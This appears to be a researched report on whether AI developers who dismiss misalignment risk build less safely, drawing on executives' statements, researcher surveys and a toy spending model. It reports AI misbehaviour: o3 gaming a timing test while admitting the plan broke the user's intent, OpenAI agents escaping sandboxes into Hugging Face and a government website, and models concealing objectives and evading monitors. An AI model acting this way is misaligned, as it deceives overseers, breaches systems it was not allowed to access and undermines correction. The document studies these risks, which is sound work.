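# AI developers who dismiss misalignment risk, and whether that belief makes them build unsafely

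## What developers deny when they dismiss misalignment risk

AI misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims or shows behavior that its developers did not intend and would not endorse. The leaders of AI developers, the organizations that train AI models, disagree about how dangerous misalignment could become. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and named misalignment as one route to harm (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Earlier that month, Yann LeCun said in an interview that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). LeCun shared the Turing Award for research that underlies today's AI, and he founded the AI company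 AMI Labs after leaving his post as chief AI scientist at Meta.

Dismissal is a developer's sincere belief that misalignment needs little or no dedicated work because it is impossible, trivial to prevent, or easy to repair afterwards. A developer who believes this has little reason to pay for tests of a model's behavior before release or for research into the model's goals. The company may find out too late that the belief is false, but if the belief is true, it has saved money that its worried competitors are wasting. In this report, a skeptic is someone who doubts that misalignment could cause a catastrophe, and the term does not imply that the person is wrong.

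Developers can also build unsafely because they are short of money or afraid of falling behind a competitor, and from the outside this may look just like dismissing the risk.

### What counts as misalignment

METR, an organization that tests AI models, describes a small example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program for a graphics chip. A scoring program would time the result and check its output against a known correct answer. o3 wrote code that found the answer the scoring program had already computed and returned it. The code also switched off a step that the timing depended on, so the program seemed to run almost infinitely fast. The testers then asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

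Nobody was harmed, and METR itself judged the cheating it had seen fairly benign because it was easy to detect. The behavior was still misaligned, because the testers had set the task in advance and the model did something else, and its answers showed that it could distinguish the two.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, limits misalignment to harm that a system "knowingly" causes against its developers' intent, where the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training. This excludes plain mistakes, such as when a system jokes about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral, because the harm comes from a fact outside the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment more broadly, as any tendency to act against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society.

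Philosophers also distinguish misaligned goals from misaligned behavior. If any undesirable goal counts as misalignment, some misalignment is almost certain. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. Skeptics can accept this without weakening their position, because the dispute is over serious misalignment, which could cause great damage or loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the system.

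The word "misalignment" can also be used too broadly. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects that if every bad outcome counts as proof of misalignment, the term explains any failure and nobody can test it. An aligned system can do harm by accident, and a misaligned one may do none. The objection has force in the best-known incident of 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to hold them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right about the sandboxes, but their flaws explain how the agents got out, not whether they were misaligned. That depends on whether OpenAI had intended or would endorse what they did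 once outside. According to Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, OpenAI itself described the access as unauthorized.

### Three ways to deny the risk

The most sweeping claim is that serious misalignment will not happen, because AI is a tool with no aims of its own. "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate," LeCun told the Financial Times, in an interview summarized by the news site CoinGeek. He added that the two are not linked even in humans. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day match human intelligence in all domains. He claims that a very capable machine would still be under human control. Surveys of researchers find the same "tool" view, along with an opposing "agent" view in which advanced systems develop drives of their own.

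The tool argument is a good answer to the fear of a machine that craves power, but it does not cover the o3 case, where no craving was needed. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever strategy scores well, including cheating. So a system with nothing like ambition can still do what nobody wanted. The tool argument therefore also depends on a second claim, that such behavior will stay minor as systems grow more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether today's incidents foreshadow more harmful ones.

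Other developers concede that misalignment could happen but hold that preventing it is trivial. LeCun has taken this position too, arguing that future systems will be safe by construction because they will pursue objectives that people set, within guardrails that engineers build in. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* records his comparison with airplanes, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that, given proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (Park 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

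Aviation is an odd comparison for anyone who wants to spend little on safety, because aircraft are safe through the constant work of manufacturers and regulators. Somebody who expects AI to need the same effort is not dismissing misalignment. The argument amounts to dismissal only if it assumes that a good design will produce the guardrails with little extra effort. Evidence from the models of 2025 suggested otherwise. On one task, METR added instructions telling o3 to solve the problem as intended, or not to cheat, but they had almost no effect, and o3 still cheated in most runs. The testers also noted that the behavior persisted in models from several companies, even though developers already had a commercial reason to remove it, since it annoys customers. They allowed that more ordinary training, in more varied settings, might be enough to fix it. LeCun's claim concerns a different type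 of system, so failures in language models do not refute it, but they do show that his argument depends on the new design working.

Finally, some developers dismiss the risk because they think misalignment can be repaired after it appears. According to Park, LeCun said in Seoul that developers can train language models further so that they do not give dangerous answers. LeCun also said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear and rule over people. On this argument, gradual progress gives people time to notice and correct faults. A related belief is that people can always just switch off a badly behaved system.

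A developer can repair a model only if somebody notices the fault before the damage is too great and while the developer can still change the model. The developer loses that power with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because it cannot withdraw the model. Faults can also be hard to notice. If a developer penalizes a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses; METR pointed to early experiments with that result. Anthropic told investors in a filing that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result", as quoted by Nolan. Repair is still possible, but when a model stops showing a fault, the fault may be gone or may only have become harder to detect.

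### Positions that resemble dismissal

Many people who spend little on misalignment do not dismiss it, and some of them rank other risks higher. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserve full attention and was skeptical of futuristic predictions; *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites him among the critics. One expert surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Such a person might put the chance of serious misalignment at 10% and still think the next dollar would be better spent on preventing fraud or discrimination. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, separates objections about priorities from technical ones.

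Others accept the risk and build anyway. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, research on giving AI systems the aims their developers intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported his remarks and described the companies as going full speed ahead. He called the risk from the models then on sale low, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. His view is still close to the opposite of dismissal, so if Anthropic builds unsafely, the cause is something else.

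Some denials may also serve a developer's business interests. *AI Risk Skepticism* distinguishes intellectual skepticism, which aims at the truth, from politicized skepticism, which has other motives. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, told The New York Times in 2024 that he is a strong atheist and "so I don't believe in AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals people in all areas). He also called for light regulation in Europe, which a Fortune reporter, repeating the quotation, remarked might explain some of his motivation. That is possible, but someone who sincerely thinks a danger is imaginary will also oppose rules against it, so his call for light regulation doesn't show whether business interests shaped his view.

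Worried developers are suspected of self-interest too. Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that chief executives "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". On this view, talk of extinction is a kind of advertising. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed the opposite, that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private.

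### Evidence of sincerity

The best evidence of what a company believes is its internal records, such as minutes, messages and risk assessments not written for publication. Public statements can differ from what a company knows. ExxonMobil's own scientists, for example, confirmed climate change while its publicity professed doubt. Coxon's account of private fear is also internal evidence, though it comes from one person and doesn't name anyone.

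A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can expect lawsuits, so a developer that dismisses misalignment in interviews but lists it as a danger in its prospectus needs to explain the inconsistency. However, companies list risks partly to protect themselves, and a listed risk may not be a likely one, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* points out. A worried company also may not say all it thinks. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company.

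Another test of sincerity is whether a belief persists when the person's interests change. LeCun rejected the risk while at Meta and still rejects it now that he has left, which is evidence that he is sincere. The evidence would be stronger if his new company were not developing the kind of system he calls safe.

Developers who deny misalignment risk strategically, while privately fearing it, can reveal this through their conduct. They have reason to test for misalignment quietly, to keep a new model away from the company's own computers, or to look for insurance against what it might do. A sincere dismisser would find these measures pointless. Sincere dismissers should also be able to say in advance which test result would change their minds, but a refusal proves little because people can be both honest and stubborn.

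### An illustration: how belief sets safety spending

A simple numerical example makes the effect of each denial easier to see. The numbers are invented and don't describe any actual company.

Suppose a developer must choose an amount s to spend on safety work. Let p be the chance, as the developer believes, of serious misalignment if it does no such work, and L the loss the developer expects to bear if that happens. Let k be what the developer believes it costs to cut the risk by a fixed proportion, here about 63%. The developer chooses s to minimize

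s + pL·exp(−s/k)

The first term is the bill for safety work and the second is the expected loss that remains. Each additional k dollars multiplies the remaining risk by about 0.37. It pays to go on spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when (pL/k)·exp(−s/k) = 1. Solving for s gives the best choice:

s* = k·ln(pL/k)

When pL is smaller than k the formula turns negative, and the developer should spend nothing.

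If k = $10 million and L = $10 billion, then at p = 10% the expected loss is $1 billion, or 100 times k. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the developer spends about $46 million. The table shows what happens when one belief changes at a time. Its last column gives the actual remaining risk, assuming the first developer is right about p and k.

| The developer's belief | p | k | L | Spending s* | Real remaining risk |
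|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risk, costly to reduce | 10% | $10m | $10bn | $46m | 0.1% |
| Unlikely | 1% | $10m | $10bn | $23m | 1% |
| Practically impossible | 0.1% | $10m | $10bn | $0 | 10% |
| Trivial to prevent | 10% | $1m | $10bn | $7m | 5% |
| Easy to repair | 10% | $10m | $100m | $0 | 10% |

A developer lowers its estimate of p if it believes misalignment is impossible, of k if it believes prevention is trivial, and of L if it believes the damage is repairable. A developer that thinks the risk is ten times smaller still spends half as much on safety, but one that thinks it is a hundred times smaller spends nothing. A developer that thinks prevention is trivial can point to a safety budget, and believes its spending has cut the risk to 0.01%. If safety work really costs ten times what it supposes, the true risk is 5%, five hundred times higher.

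If the beliefs in the lower rows are correct, the low spending is correct too. If k is $1 million, for example, $7 million is enough. A small safety budget reflects what a developer believes, or some other pressure on it, but isn't by itself evidence of a mistake.

A developer that thinks the problem is hopeless will spend nothing on it, just like one that thinks it is imaginary. If k rises to $1 billion while p stays at 10% and L at $10 billion, the best choice is again zero.

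### Rival causes of unsafe building

The model omits several factors, each of which can make a developer spend too little, or at least make the developer's beliefs harder to infer from its budget.

Competition is the largest other cause of low safety spending. Safety work takes time as well as money, and a late release can lose customers. Suppose each dollar of safety work costs the developer c dollars once the delay is counted. The developer's best safety budget is then k·ln(pL/(ck)). With c = 10 and p = 10%, that is $23 million, exactly what a developer with no competitors would spend if it believed p to be 1%. The budget alone therefore can't show whether a developer is responding to competition or believes the risk is low. Huamani reported that Coxon blamed competition when he resigned, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and foreign developers than about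 safety. Huamani also reported that Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety before speed where the two conflict. A shortage of money can also limit safety spending, since a developer with only $5 million cannot spend $46 million, however large it believes the risk to be.

L counts only what the developer itself expects to lose. A company cannot lose more than it has, and a catastrophe would fall mostly on other people. Nolan notes that Anthropic concedes in its filing that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover one. Actual sums are far smaller. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns the chatbot Grok, reserved over $500 million for possible litigation losses, some of them connected with sexual images that Grok produced. The images came from modes the company itself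 offered, so this was not a misalignment case, but it gives a sense of scale. If L is $500 million in the model, a developer that believes in a 10% risk spends $16 million, and one that believes in a 1% risk spends nothing. A developer can therefore take misalignment seriously and still do very little about it if it considers only its own losses.

Reputation usually has the opposite effect, because a public failure drives customers away and so raises L. But it also gives developers an incentive to favor safety work that outsiders can see.

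Well-behaved models also sell better. Customers do not want a coding assistant that fakes its results, so even a developer that puts p at zero will pay to stop it. Such a company may have a large team working on model behavior and still dismiss misalignment risk completely. It has no commercial reason to look for faults that customers never notice.

A skeptical interview and a small safety budget are not enough to show that belief, rather than other pressures, caused a developer to build unsafely. The evidence should show that the people who made the decision already held the belief. A memo that cancels a safety test because "the risk isn't real" would be strong evidence of this, while one that cites a competitor's upcoming release would point strongly to competition. Without such documents, comparisons can help. If belief matters, two developers with similar money and competitors but different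 beliefs should treat misalignment differently, and a developer should change its practice when a leader with other views takes over and little else changes. Other differences may also explain either result, so several comparisons are better evidence than one.

The kinds of safety work a developer skips also help show why it skips them. A company that is rushed or short of money will tend to cut every kind. One that dismisses misalignment will keep testing whether criminals can misuse its model, but skip tests of what the model does unprompted. The most telling case is a well-funded developer skipping a precaution that costs almost nothing and delays nothing. Neither competition nor lack of money can explain that omission, though carelessness might.

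## What surveys of AI researchers show

Internal records would best show what a developer's leaders believe, but few are public. Surveys, which are easier to find, measure how common skeptical beliefs are among AI researchers in general, the profession from which developers hire, but they reach very few of the people who run a developer.

### How many researchers hold dismissive beliefs

Field's survey came closest to measuring dismissal directly. It asked researchers how much they agreed with nine statements about AI risk, based on the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. The table shows the answers to six of the statements, with means on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

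| Statement | Agree | Mean, all | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.06 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 2.98 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
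| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.17 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The statements about tools and about turning AIs off come closest to dismissal, and a little over a third of respondents accepted each.

More people, 43%, agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but that is a much weaker claim. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and keeps reading that it is 50% can reasonably call it overstated. The 43% who agreed and the 77% who wanted researchers to be concerned add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of them held both views.

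Field's survey had too few people from industry to show reliably what developers believe. Industry respondents were the most likely to call the risks overstated and to see AI as a tool, but the least likely to think that safety work wastes time. Only 16% of respondents worked in industry, probably 14 people. The percentages Field gives for each occupation (66.3, 16.3, 9.3 and 8.1) fit a total of 86 people, not 111, which would also mean only seven or eight safety researchers. With 14 people, a mean is uncertain by about 0.6 points in either direction, twice the gap between industry and academia on whether the risks are overstated.

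None of Field's statements covers the belief that misalignment is trivial to prevent. The best evidence on that belief is older. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The survey summarized a version of the alignment problem from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a highly advanced system will carry out people's instructions to the letter, even when the result is something they never wanted. Of those asked, 57% thought this problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI, and 54% called it very important or among the most important in the field. This suggests that few researchers think prevention is trivial, at least for advanced systems. Respondents did not generally think the problem more valuable to work on today than other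 problems, but 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

Grace's team also asked 671 of the respondents why people worry about future risks from AI. Of these, 55% attributed the worry largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. As in Field's survey, many researchers seem to reject the fears they hear about but still accept that there is a real technical problem.

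### The "tool" view and unfamiliarity with safety research

Field found that respondents who expected AIs to be tools without goals were also more likely to call the risks overstated, to trust the off switch and to want AGI soon. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". People with the opposing view, of AI as an "uncontrollable agent", expect advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation and believe researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Trust in the off switch averaged 3.4 among respondents who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build it.

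If a developer's leader holds the tool view as a whole, then both p, the chance of serious misalignment, and L, the loss it would cause, will be low in the spending example above, and the safety budget can reach zero sooner than it would if only one were low. Correlated answers do not prove that researchers form two camps, because the same correlations would appear if people were spread evenly along one scale from relaxed to worried. Fifty-one percent of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, with almost identical means for academics and industry, so that expectation is common well beyond safety researchers.

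Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing safety research than from disagreeing with it. Field bases this on how well survey respondents knew four terms from that research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same intermediate things, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. For example, a system told to cut a factory's energy use and one told to win at chess will both do worse if someone shuts them down before they finish.

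Respondents who knew this term less well were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (R = −0.23). Familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers (the square of the correlation). Field concludes that the relationship is strong, but a correlation of this size doesn't justify that. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew that term at least fairly well, 15% trusted the off switch, compared with 41% of the others.

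Even a strong link between knowing about AI safety and worrying about AI would not show which causes the other. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, where they would have learned the terms, and they were probably already worried when they joined. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern and added the same caution. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median chance of 9% for human extinction or something comparably bad, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Field also had respondents read short texts about AI, most of them warnings, and their answers barely changed, which is another reason to doubt that ignorance explains much of the lack of worry.

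Field's abstract makes the surveyed researchers look less informed than they were. It mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, and 37% knew at least a little. Since 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, at least 14% of respondents accepted something close to the idea but had at most heard its name.

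### What worries researchers most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers in June and July 2024 what one thing most worried them about AI, and let them answer in their own words. Of the 4,260 people in the analysis, 3,718 answered this question. Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% alignment and control. Malicious use came first with 11%, ahead of misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). The team concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about how people use it.

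Researchers who name something other than misalignment as their top worry may still want precautions against it. A researcher who thinks misalignment is impossible and worries about jobs gives the same answer as one who fears both but fears unemployment slightly more, so the question does not measure dismissal. The only plainly dismissive group is the 1.4% who said that nothing worried them, one of whom wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software."

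More researchers express concern about misalignment when they can rate each danger separately. Grace's team asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. False information again ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. But more than 30% said the same about each of the other scenarios, including one in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe.

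The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes coding thousands of them by hand and acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment were separate categories. Together they come to 12%, or somewhat less because one answer could fall into as many as three categories, which is about the same as malicious use. But the various kinds of misuse add up to nearly 25%, so combining categories doesn't change the team's main finding that more researchers worry about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself.

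O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits equal or outweigh its risks, compared with 57% in a survey of the British public. People can hold this view and still take the risks seriously. In Grace's survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from very advanced AI more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Another survey, summarized by O'Donovan and colleagues, found that 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits. The head of an AI company who sees both might build quickly and also spend heavily on safety.

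### A 5% chance of catastrophe

Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. The median had also been 5% in 2016 and 2022.

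Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined an invitation to take part in the survey after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his reasons. He said that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines better than people at everything will exist, which not every researcher believes. He thought that almost any answers to such questions could support alarming conclusions, and that a careful analysis of each risk would be more useful.

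Many researchers share Dietterich's doubt about that assumption. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Field's respondents were split on whether AGI is too far away to worry about. A person can believe that very advanced AI would carry a 5% risk of disaster, expect nobody to build it for a century, and see no reason to spend money on the problem now. A developer who holds this belief about timing will have the same small safety budget as one who dismisses misalignment risk.

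Still, the assumption does not explain the 5%. Grace and colleagues also asked about human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, in three wordings that included no assumption, and the medians were again 5% or 10%.

The survey answers show how much a question's wording matters. One version covered human extinction or disempowerment through any future advances in AI. Another covered only the cases where this happens because people can't control AI. The narrower event should be less likely, yet 51% of respondents gave it a chance of at least 10%, compared with 47% for the broader one. Different people answered each version, so the gap may be chance. But because people favor round numbers, this small gap was enough to make the median 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the broader one.

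Wording affected other answers much more. Respondents as a group gave even odds that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same odds for machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Grace and colleagues themselves write that experts' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

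In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, which Grace and colleagues cite, 64% disagreed that it is plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This gives a very different impression of the field, which may be partly because the researchers came from different conferences. The type of question also differed, and some people probably call an event implausible and then give it a 5% chance when asked for a number. With the other figures in the spending example unchanged, a developer that believes the risk is 5% spends about $39 million on safety, while one that treats "implausible" as 0.1% or less spends nothing.

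Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained to Scientific American that the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. This seriously limits what the survey shows about misalignment, since an extremely bad outcome could also come from terrorists or dictators using AI that does exactly what they want. Only the version of the question about human inability to control AI isolates loss of control. Grace defended the survey by saying it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The survey is useful for that purpose, and it disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular probability.

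### Who answers and who does not

O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people to take their survey. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started it. Of those invited, 5,318 (5.3%) finished and 4,260 (4.3%) were included in the analysis. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace's defense of the methods of AI Impacts' own survey, compares the 4.3%, rounded to 4%, with the 15% that AI Impacts achieved in 2023. That 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question, and 14% reached the end.

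A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who don't respond hold different views from those who do. Field suspected that researchers already interested in safety were more likely to reply, which would make skepticism look rarer than it is. The forecasting review notes that surveys may instead attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would bias the results in the other direction. AI Impacts tried to limit both biases by paying respondents $50 and sending an invitation that mentioned only the future of AI progress. It also found that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5% as everyone else, so that figure cannot have come only from people already worried about the risk.

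Some skeptics may still have left after seeing the questions, as Dietterich did. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. Even if all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share of people giving it at least 5% would fall only from 58% to about 49%, and the median would drop to just under 5%. But more than 80% of the people who received the invitation never opened the survey, and nobody knows what they think.

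### Newer surveys

All of these researchers answered before the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, and most answered before AI agents could do much work on their own. AI Impacts ran another wave of its survey in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but the AI Impacts blog still listed none in January 2026.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, a method in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The 272 participants rated 24 risks. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if current practice continued. With practical countermeasures, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. Misalignment is not one of the five, although dangerous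 capabilities would make it worse. These percentages can't be compared with the 5% from 2023, because the study set its threshold for catastrophe far below extinction, for example at over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts assigned the greatest responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), an article from November, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, when Grace's team asked what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. The questions are too different for the two results to show whether opinion has shifted. Researchers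 may also want to slow AI down because of unemployment or concentrated power, so support for slowing down doesn't show how many dismiss misalignment risk.

### Why researchers' views say little about decision-makers

Most of the people in these surveys work at universities. Academics made up 66% of Field's sample, and 77% of O'Donovan's respondents worked in universities or research organizations. The other 23% included government and company employees. In the AI Impacts survey, the share of people from industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents.

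Surveys that compare AI researchers in companies and universities find small differences. In Grace's survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5% in both groups, and Karanam reports that existential risk was the top worry of about 3% in both. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, and 7% of them named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 4% of researchers elsewhere. These results don't suggest that researchers in companies are generally more likely to dismiss misalignment. But "industry" includes people who do AI research for banks or carmakers, who may never have worked on a large general-purpose model.

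Surveys may also underrepresent senior people. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that busy senior people are less likely to answer them. In Grace's data, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. Those who did respond held much the same views as their juniors, so the gap probably did little to skew the results for researchers. That may not hold for chief executives, who may have reached the job through business and never published a paper.

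The leaders of AI developers are also not a random sample of the profession. Founders appoint themselves, investors choose whom to fund, and people who think advanced AI would be a catastrophe may refuse to build it. This selection could make dismissal of the risk more common among leaders than among researchers, or less common, since some people have founded AI companies because the risk worried them.

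A few people decide what a developer trains, tests and releases, and the median opinion among researchers does not constrain them, so even a perfect survey of researchers would measure the wrong quantity. If only 10% of researchers dismissed misalignment risk, and ten developers each drew a leader at random from all researchers, the chance that at least one leader dismissed it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, this belief can be dangerous even when few researchers hold it.

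A more useful survey would cover the people who approve training runs and releases, with separate questions on whether misalignment can happen, how hard it is to prevent and whether they could repair it in time. There are so few of these people that it would be hard to keep their answers anonymous, and without anonymity they would have the same reasons not to be fully candid as they do in interviews. Their answers would be easier to fake than what their companies test, publish and pay for.

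## Mistral and xAI: opposite beliefs, failing safety grades

Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, says the extreme risks of AI are science fiction. Elon Musk, who founded the developer xAI, told a jury in 2026 that AI "could kill us all". Both companies got an F in the July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, for which outside experts graded nine developers at the request of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The two F grades suggest that leaders' beliefs don't determine how carefully their companies build.

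### What Mensch has said

Mensch co-founded Mistral in 2023 after working at Google DeepMind. Mistral's first model, 7B, would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which its competitors' chatbots refused to do. Mensch said at a conference run by the news site Sifted that this "was not a mistake". He compared a model to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary software. If the comparison holds, most of the responsibility for safety falls on whoever builds a product with the model.

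In 2024, Mistral's chief executive called other executives' fascination with AGI "very religious" and said that the talk about it "is about creating God" (Hogg, 2025, *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*). But he also expected AI to force many workers to retrain within about two years, faster than in earlier technological revolutions. So he believed AI would be powerful, but doubted that machines would outdo people at everything.

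At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an international agency for AI like the one for atomic energy. He thought superintelligence could arrive within a couple of years. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had warned in a January essay that people could use AI to make biological weapons. On February 20, Mensch told Le Monde and the radio station France Inter that such warnings were "mostly distraction tactics". He called the extreme risks "still science fiction" and said the real danger in the near future was AI's influence on how people think and vote. He added that the people talking about extreme risks owned the tools that could exert this influence.

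By June he was accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of marketing fear. franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) summarizes his view that the two companies wanted regulation only to stop competitors from catching up. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told CNBC in September that the American safety debate "has been a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". The day before he spoke, OpenAI had cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, saying it did not meet the company's safety standards. Earlier that month, an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission.

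In the same interview, Mensch said that agents with many tools can "go and do things that you do not expect" and that companies need systems to contain them. He does not deny misalignment altogether, but he does deny that it could lead to a catastrophe, which makes him a skeptic. Whether he also dismisses the risk depends on how much work he thinks containment takes, which is unclear from the interview.

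### How well his reasons hold up

Mensch's worry about influence is serious. In January, he told students at his old university that AI systems have ten times the power of social networks to influence people, according to École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026). He warned that if two companies owned the portals through which everyone gets information, they would have too much power to control thought. The tenfold figure is hard to check, but the worry doesn't depend on it. However, this is an argument about which risks to prioritize, and AI could both distort elections and escape human control.

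His claim about regulation rests on ordinary economics, since a large company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts smaller competitors more. Suppose a law required every developer to run safety tests costing $20 million a year. Anthropic would hardly notice, while Mistral might have to train a smaller model. In June 2026 The Next Web put Mistral's latest valuation at about €11.7 billion and Anthropic's at roughly $965 billion, around 70 times as much.

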